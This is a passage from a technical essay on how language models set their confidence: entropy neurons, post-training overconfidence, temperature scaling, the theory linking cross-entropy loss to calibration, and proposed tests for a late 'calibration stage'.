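where $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$ is the change that direct logit attribution predicts. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.31 instead of 0.5. On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, Rushing and Nanda found that this compensation offset around 30% of the effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication because it varied so much.

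Some methods freeze the scale to avoid this compensation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the scale as a constant when computing gradients, so that a component's importance doesn't depend on how its removal rescales everything else. This makes sense for finding which components favour one token over another, but it would attribute none of the drop in the top token's probability, from 0.87 to 0.73, to the neuron in the example.

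## What post-training does to these components

Most of the evidence on individual neurons comes from base models, which have only learned to predict text. Chat models also go through post-training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then train on human preferences or on rewards for correct solutions. Post-training often makes a model overconfident.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU of 10.8% for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, 16.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and 23.8% for Gemma-3-27B. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) reports 14% to 20% for four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That range probably overstates the usual damage to calibration, because the researchers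 chose especially poorly calibrated models and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

Post-training may have weakened the late components that limit confidence. Or it may have left them unchanged but caused the rest of the network to increase confidence by more than they can offset.

### The same neurons before and after

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* looked for changes in the entropy neurons of three model families. In each model's last MLP, the researchers kept the quarter of neurons with the longest output vectors, then took the ten with the lowest LogitVar. They compared each base model's ten with those of its post-trained versions:

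| Base model | Post-trained version | Neurons in common (of 10) | Change in the shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT only | 10 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 8 | 0.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | SFT only | 8 | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Instruct | 9 | 0.03% |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruct | 9 | 1.9% |

The last column shows the average change in a neuron's vector length divided by the size of its log LogitVar, as a share of the typical value. Two random sets of ten from the same quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons would share about 0.03 neurons on average. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence.

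The overlap is convincing, but I don't think the conclusion follows from it. Both selection criteria use only a neuron's output vector and the unembedding matrix, which determine what the neuron does when it is active. How active it is depends on its input weights and the residual stream, and the comparison covers neither. The comparison also lacks a control group, and if fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, ten neurons picked by almost any stable criterion would overlap about as much.

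Even if a neuron is equally active before and after post-training, its effect on temperature can differ. In the earlier worked example, a neuron adds 3 along a null direction to a residual stream with $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, which gives a temperature of 1.58. If post-training doubled $u$, adding 3 would give a temperature of only 1.19. If the neuron instead became a third as active, the temperature would be 1.14. The neuron's output vector would be the same in all three cases.

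One way to settle the matter is to run both models on the same text and give the post-trained model the base model's activations for these neurons:

$$x' = x_{\text{post}} + \sum_i \bigl(n_i^{\text{base}} - n_i^{\text{post}}\bigr)\,w_{out,i}^{\text{post}}$$

A change in the neurons' activity would explain much of the overconfidence if the entropy and ECE moved most of the way back to the base model's values, but not if they hardly moved. Repeating each model's mean ablation with the normalization scale frozen would then show whether the neurons have lost some of their influence on the temperature.

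Ablating low-LogitVar neurons lowered the entropy in Kuleshova and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, so these neurons still affect confidence after post-training. The study included no base models for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training weakened the effect.

### Different confidence from the same weights

Changes in activity are likely, because a post-trained model's confidence depends heavily on its input. G. and Lindsey (2026) report in *From Simulation to Enaction* that, with the same weights, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting.

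Some of this gap must come from the text itself, since chat replies are more predictable than web pages. A fairer test used answers to the same 20 prompts, written by the model itself and by four other models. The model's entropy was lower on its own answers, and lower still when the formatting marked the text as the assistant's turn. The base model's entropy on the same texts was nearly equal regardless of which model wrote them, and formatting had only a modest effect. In instruction-tuned models of about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text, but the difference was close to zero at 2 billion parameters, so studies of small models could miss the effect.

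OLMo-3 32B has public checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model showed almost no advantage for its own text. SFT produced an advantage only in the assistant's turn, preference training extended it to the other formats, and reinforcement learning increased it. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and this signal causally changes the output entropy. They didn't test whether it acts through entropy neurons.

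If a model almost always continues its own reply with the same token, an entropy of 0.02 nats describes its behaviour accurately, so low entropy here isn't necessarily a calibration error. The ECE figures for post-trained models instead concern whether the chosen answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning also lowers entropy on text the model only reads. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found this for prompts given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The drop was larger on competition mathematics, which resembled the training problems, than on an instruction-following test. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token of a reply fell steadily as Pythia 2.8B trained on human preferences.

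### Where in the network the change appears

Luo and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version layer by layer on MMLU. They used the logit lens to read each model's probabilities for the answer letters, then measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1.

When the models chose the same answer, their intermediate layers stayed close but the post-trained model ended up more confident, which Luo and colleagues call confidence drift. When the models chose different answers, their divergence jumped at one intermediate layer, which they call process drift. A change in late scaling could produce confidence drift but not process drift, because temperature scaling doesn't change which answer is most likely.

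If confidence drift does arise late, it arises where entropy neurons act, which is another reason not to rule them out yet. But the divergence is a coarse measure of where the drift arises. If one model gives the better of two options 0.80 and the other gives it 0.99, the divergence is only 0.08, so modest differences in confidence could build up over many layers without standing out. Agreement in the early layers is also weak evidence that the drift starts later, because the logit lens can't yet recover an answer there.

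Two studies of reasoning models also found that entropy drops in the upper layers. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the entropy of base Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while a version trained with reinforcement learning stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) found that entropy stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply in the last few. Joshi and colleagues saw the reverse in Phi-2, where a late correction in the last layers made the model less confident.

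*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* points out that reinforcement learning directly optimizes the final layer's distribution, but the resulting updates can change weights throughout the network, so this doesn't show that the cause is in the last layers. Both studies also read probabilities from intermediate layers that never had to produce sensible ones, and neither identifies a component responsible for the drop.

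### How much one temperature repairs

If post-training had only changed the overall scale of the logits, dividing them by a single number should restore calibration. Three studies tried this with a temperature fitted on questions with known answers:

| Model | Temperature fitted on | ECE before | ECE after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 10.8% | 1.5% | Luo and colleagues |
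| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MMLU | 16.7% | 2.3% | Luo and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | MMLU | 23.8% | 5.2% | Luo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Similar multiple-choice questions | 19.5% | 11.3% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Similar multiple-choice questions | 17.8% | 2.2% | Jin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | General instructions | 17.8% | 25.1% | Jin and colleagues |

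The last two rows come from *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A temperature fitted on the same kind of question as the test nearly eliminated the calibration error, but one fitted on another kind of text made it worse. The same happened with Vicuna-7B, while in OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B the temperature fitted on other text reduced the error. It isn't clear why temperature scaling helped so much less when Xiao and colleagues applied it to the model in those two rows. The test questions differed somewhat, and Xiao and colleagues fitted the temperature by minimizing ECE, whereas Jin, Wang and colleagues minimized the cross-entropy loss.

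So on a single benchmark, the error often behaves like a wrong temperature. This is little evidence of its cause, because a fitted temperature can correct average overconfidence whether it comes from weaker entropy neurons or from changes twenty layers earlier. The poor transfer is more informative, because it means the right temperature depends on the task. An entropy neuron could in principle supply a temperature that varies by task, but these models evidently don't adjust their confidence well enough across tasks.

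Luo and colleagues also tried to fit the temperature without using correct answers, taking the base model's confidence as the target. Matching the base model on every question hardly helped, leaving the ECE at 10.3%. They argue that when post-training changes an answer, the base model gives the new answer a low probability, so matching it makes the post-trained model underconfident. Their full method still fits only one temperature, but it also compares how the two models' predictions develop after the layer where they diverge. This reduced the ECE to 2.9%.

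Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the training objective. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, preference training may teach the model to choose it nearly every time. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. Briefly fine-tuning Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B on multiple-choice questions cut the ECE from 19.5% to 2.4% and raised accuracy from 62% to 64%. On a benchmark not used in the fine-tuning, fine-tuning did no better than a temperature fitted on the same questions (both gave an ECE of about 7%). These results don't show which layers caused the overconfidence, because fine-tuning can compensate for a change in one part of the model by changing another.

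### Confidence over a chain of reasoning

Different kinds of post-training also change when a model's confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned from a larger model's correct solutions (SFT), and another from rewards for correct answers (RL). The third used on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

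The researchers measured how peaked the next-token distribution was before the solution began, and tested whether this predicted success. They then sampled many solutions and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four benchmarks:

| Further training | AUROC before the solution | Majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
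|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.32 means that the RL model tended to be more confident in its first token on problems it went on to fail. This may have little to do with difficulty, because the first token mostly reflects phrasing. Later in the solution, its confidence did separate right solutions from wrong ones, so filtering by confidence helped. The distilled model showed the opposite trend on one set of competition problems, where it gradually became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

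A single temperature can do little to correct this, because it rarely changes which solutions receive higher confidence. The study covers only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### What a model says about its certainty

Well-calibrated token probabilities don't ensure that a statement like "I'm 90% sure" is accurate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In base Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence.

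The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, roughly as unrelated directions would be. Their cosine was below 0.04 at every layer, and two random vectors with this many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Perpendicular probes can still give correlated readings, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. These sets overlapped hardly more than random sets would.

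However, how separate the two signals are depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar instead computed each direction by subtracting average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 with a prompt that asked only for a rating, and −0.63 with one that also asked for a solution. They attribute the reversal to reasoning that contaminates the confidence signal. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the request to solve the problem must be enough to cause the reversal.

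The direction for stated confidence survives post-training, much as the entropy neurons do. Adding or subtracting a vector taken from base Llama-3.1-8B moved the instruction-tuned version's average stated confidence from 88% to between 11% and 96%. In base models, using the accuracy probe to choose how far to shift stated confidence on each question cut its ECE on mathematics problems from 15–36% to 3–11%. A model that overstates its confidence may therefore still have information about its accuracy.

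Late scaling can't supply that information by itself. Suppose a model is about to state its confidence as a percentage, and "95", "80" and "50" have logits of 6, 4 and 2. At a temperature of 2, "95" still has the highest logit, so greedy decoding picks it either way. With sampling, the average stated figure falls from about 92 to 87, but only because the other two numbers happen to be lower. The temperature describes uncertainty about which number comes next. A model could predict perfectly how often people write "95% sure" and still repeat their overconfidence.

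The architecture also limits what a model can report about its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two possible accounts of stated confidence. It could be a readout of the probabilities that produced the answer or draw on separate signals. In either case, the model can't read the output its last-layer entropy neurons produced at the answer, because no later attention layer carries that output to subsequent tokens. The neurons' adjustment can affect a later statement only by changing which answer token the software samples. Signals of uncertainty from earlier layers remain available, but the model has to use them separately when it states its confidence.

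G. and Lindsey found a similar separation. The models they studied could report whether someone else had written the start of a reply, but this ability relied on a different mechanism from the one that lowered entropy on the models' own text.

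## Why next-token training rewards adjustable confidence

Pretraining measures a model's next-token loss, not its calibration. Minimizing that loss still creates an incentive for components that scale the logits, but doesn't guarantee that they will appear.

### The best single temperature

Suppose a model's logits $z$ are fixed and the only thing left to choose is a number $\beta$ that multiplies all of them, which is 1 divided by the temperature. If $y$ is the token that came next, the average loss is

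$$L(\beta) = \mathrm{mean}\Bigl[\ln\sum_j e^{\beta z_j} - \beta z_y\Bigr]$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \mathrm{mean}\Bigl[\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y\Bigr]$$

where $p_j$ are the model's probabilities at the current $\beta$. The slope is zero when the average logit of the true token equals the average logit expected under the model's own probabilities. If the true tokens' logits are lower than that on average, the model is overconfident, and a higher temperature reduces the loss.

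*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this condition identifies a single best temperature as long as the model's top choice is sometimes wrong. If the top choice is always right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. The paper also shows that the slope equals the average loss minus the average entropy, all divided by $\beta$. The two averages are therefore equal at the best temperature, which is why the gap between them could serve as a rough measure of overconfidence in GPT-2 XL.

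Suppose the three tokens with logits of 6, 4 and 2 are correct 70%, 20% and 10% of the time over many such positions. The correct token's logit then averages 5.2, but the model's probabilities imply an average of 5.7. A temperature of 1.89 minimizes the loss, lowering it from 0.94 to 0.81 nats. The probabilities become 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, which are close to the true rates but not equal, because one temperature can't correct three probabilities independently.

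### A different temperature for each context

Now suppose half of these positions are in repeated passages, where the three tokens are correct 95%, 4% and 1% of the time. The other half are in unfamiliar text, where the rates are 45%, 36% and 19%. The overall rates are the same as before, but the best temperature is now different in each half:

| Temperature | Loss in repeated text | Loss in unfamiliar text | Average loss |
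|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0.26 | 1.62 | 0.94 |
| 1.89 everywhere | 0.45 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 in repeated text, 5.0 in unfamiliar text | 0.23 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

Using a single temperature for all text lowers the average loss but makes predictions in repeated text worse. A model that can distinguish repeated text from other text can do better by using a different temperature for each.

A small extension of the derivation shows how gradient descent could find such a rule. Let $h$ be some feature of the context that a late component can detect, and let a weight $a$ control how the temperature responds to it, with $\beta = e^{ah}$. Then

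$$\frac{dL}{da} = \mathrm{mean}\bigl[h\,(\ell - H)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss at a position and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction there. If $h$ is 1 in repeated text and 0 elsewhere, the weight stops changing only when the average loss in repeated text equals the average entropy there. The same holds for every other context that the component can detect and respond to separately. A real neuron's effect on the scale has a more complicated form, but its weights still receive a gradient that depends on $\ell - H$. A gradient of this kind could have taught neuron 11.2378 to hedge.

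Weight decay keeps training from meeting the condition exactly. The condition applies only to the training text and to features the component can detect.

Earlier layers could produce logits that already have the right scale in every context, so the derivation doesn't require a separate component for confidence. But a separate component might be easier to learn, because one neuron can rescale any prediction through the normalization scale, while neurons that write to the logits directly would need a different combination for each set of candidate tokens.

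### Fitting a temperature after training

Developers can also set the temperature after training. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that many image and text classifiers of the time were overconfident, and that a single temperature fitted on held-out examples was often the most effective correction. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a 1958 paper by Cox, who tested the calibration of yes-or-no predictions by fitting $\beta$, where $\beta = 1$ meant that no correction was needed.

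A network trained on cross-entropy can still need a temperature fitted to the same loss, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Once a classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, it can keep lowering the training loss by becoming more confident, even if that confidence isn't justified on new examples. In one of their image classifiers, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss got worse. Language models have less opportunity to overfit this way during pretraining, because they train on far more data and usually see most of it only a few times.

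Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input, so in the example above it could reach a loss of 0.81 but not 0.64. Mattei and Loureiro describe extensions in which a second neural network chooses the temperature for each input. A late neuron could play a similar role inside a language model.

Temperature scaling is provably the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a model's top choice. More flexible adjustments, such as multiplying the logits by a fitted matrix, can correct errors that a temperature can't, but they can also change that choice.

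### When no simple adjustment would help

The temperature condition concerns a single adjustment, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved a more general result for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a group of predictions of which only 60% come true. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the loss on those predictions by about 0.023 nats. So if no such replacement can lower the loss, the model must be calibrated.

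The theorem extends this to models that are only nearly calibrated. Let $g$ be the logit of "yes". The allowed adjustments add an amount to $g$ that depends only on $g$, is never more than 4 in either direction, and changes no faster than $g$ does. The post-processing gap $G$ is how much the best such adjustment would reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a smooth measure of calibration error $\epsilon$, which doesn't depend on bins as ECE does,

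$$2\epsilon^2 \le G \le 4\epsilon$$

A model with a gap of 0.005 nats therefore has a calibration error of at most 0.05. Conversely, a calibration error of 0.05 means a simple adjustment could reduce the loss by 0.005 to 0.2 nats. Because the lower bound depends on the square of the calibration error, a noticeable error can raise the loss very little.

Błasiok and colleagues use this result to explain why large networks are often calibrated without any special training. A few extra layers could make any of these simple adjustments, so a network trained for long enough has probably already learned the useful ones. They prove this for an idealized form of training that penalizes complexity, but their argument for ordinary gradient descent is informal.

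The argument also fails for models that can't represent the adjustment. Logistic regression, for example, can only fit an S-shaped curve. If the true probability is 0 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right, even the curve with the lowest possible loss is poorly calibrated. The argument doesn't cover overfitting either, because training lowers the loss on training data, while calibration on new data depends on the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues explain the overconfident classifiers of 2017 this way.

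The allowed adjustments depend only on the prediction, not the context. A model could therefore have no gap and still be underconfident in repeated text and overconfident in unfamiliar text, as long as the two errors cancel among predictions with the same confidence. Ruling that out requires adjustments that can also depend on the kind of text.

### From tokens to answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the meaning of whole answers. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, its most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is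 0.7.

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment in a certain family would lower its loss. Each adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the model's most common answer, by an amount that depends on the semantic confidence. The rest of the argument is partly heuristic. Pretraining should already have made any adjustment that is easy to learn, and these are easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first token.

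This led to three predictions:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a single word or a full sentence.
- Reinforcement learning and preference training can break this calibration, because they don't minimize cross-entropy on text.
- Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, can also break it, because the model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

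Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. These are the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems:

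| Model | Single-word answer | Full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| 8B base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| 14B base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| 4B post-trained | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The base models fit the predictions well. With chain of thought they became underconfident, which can happen when the most common answer is nearly always right but makes up only a modest share of the samples. The post-trained models were worse calibrated than the base models on direct answers but better calibrated with chain of thought. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts where to expect calibration but not how large the error will be elsewhere.

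The errors near 0.95 may be unreliable. An overconfident model's calibration error can't be larger than the share of questions it gets wrong, so these models must have answered only about 5% of the problems correctly. Nakkiran and colleagues note that some models, especially Qwen, began reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. They discarded responses with more than 15 characters before the first line break, but a short first line of reasoning could have passed this filter and been counted as a wrong answer.

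Comparing versions of one model gives cleaner evidence about post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers still minimizes cross-entropy. Both the base Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned this way were better calibrated than a version that also went through preference training.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism by training a small set of added weights to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles. Calibration errors tended to be larger where the prediction was harder to learn. The test doesn't use correct answers, so it isn't just another measure of accuracy. But it covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one set of problems. Many of the harder ones used chain of thought, so other effects of chain of thought could explain part of the pattern.

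These results don't identify which component calibrates the model. The theorems concern the model's outputs and would hold equally well if every layer contributed a little. A temperature adjustment in the late layers also can't produce semantic calibration by itself. If a model's first token could be "Paris", "It's" or "Rome", flattening the distribution might move probability from "Paris" to "It's", which could still lead to the answer "It's Paris". Changing semantic confidence requires shifting probability according to the answer each token is likely to lead to.

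### Why confidence drifts in long outputs

Pretraining sets a model's confidence on human-written text, but when the model generates text, each prediction also depends on its own earlier tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of models' predictions on their own text with their loss on human text. The two should match if the model's text resembles human text and the temperature is right.

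They tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and code. Each model received 128 tokens of human text, in some cases after a prompt, and then generated up to 1,024 more. As the text got longer, the model's per-token loss on the human continuation stayed about constant or fell slightly, while its entropy on its own continuation kept rising. In theory, this can happen even when a model is accurate. If the model differs slightly from the true distribution, the gap between entropy and loss at step $t$ can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, so quadrupling the length can double the gap.

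Making models ten times larger shrank the gap by about half on code, but by only about 11% on articles and stories. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes produces a rare token that it barely saw in training, which makes everything after it less predictable. Ordinary text has a longer tail of rare tokens than code does, so more data helps less. This explanation is still tentative because there were only three datasets.

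Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text. The optimality condition predicts this if a temperature of 1 is already close to the best value on human text. Instruction tuning had a similar effect, and in the largest models it made the entropy too low. Pretraining does little to train a component that sets the temperature to correct the drift, because the drift appears only in text that the model generates.

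Cao and colleagues prove that it is possible in principle to correct the drift without raising the loss. Their method adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. The method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step. It also differs from temperature scaling because it can change the ranking of the tokens.

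### How to recognize a calibration stage

The theory predicts that base models will often be calibrated, but we need experiments on particular late components to show that they are responsible. The most common experiment is to ablate a component and see whether the loss rises. A rise in loss is weak evidence by itself, because removing almost any useful component raises the loss.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the other half, and both probabilities are accurate. Its loss is 0.33 nats. If ablating a component removes the information that separates the two halves, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time. The loss would more than double to 0.69 nats, but the ECE would be zero in both cases, so the component supplied knowledge without improving calibration.

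A small change in loss also doesn't show that a component is unimportant for calibration. If a model is right 80% of the time and ablating the component raises its confidence from 0.80 to 0.85, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.05, but the loss rises by only 0.009 nats, or less than 2%.

A group of late components would qualify as a calibration stage if it met five criteria:

1. It changes confidence but not ranking. Ablating the components should rarely change the top token. Otherwise they also help decide what the model predicts.

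2. Its activity tracks likely error. Among positions where the model would be equally confident without the components, they should flatten the prediction more where it is more likely to be wrong. As with neuron 11.2378, comparing the loss on right and wrong predictions isn't enough to show this.

3. Removing it worsens ECE and not only the loss. The test should use text similar to the training text, since the theory doesn't predict good calibration on unfamiliar material.

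4. Refitting one global temperature doesn't undo the damage. If it does, the components supplied only a constant that any other part of the model could have provided. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares image classifiers both before and after temperature scaling for a related reason, since general overconfidence can hide other differences between models. The ECE also has to be measured separately for different kinds of text. In the example with repeated and unfamiliar text, a single temperature of 1.89 gives an overall ECE of only 0.02, but confidence is 0.27 too low in repeated text and 0.23 too high in unfamiliar text.

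5. It can be located. Ablating a limited set of components should cause most of the damage, and ablating equally many others in the same layers should cause much less. If calibration depends a little on every layer, the model may be well calibrated without having a calibration stage.
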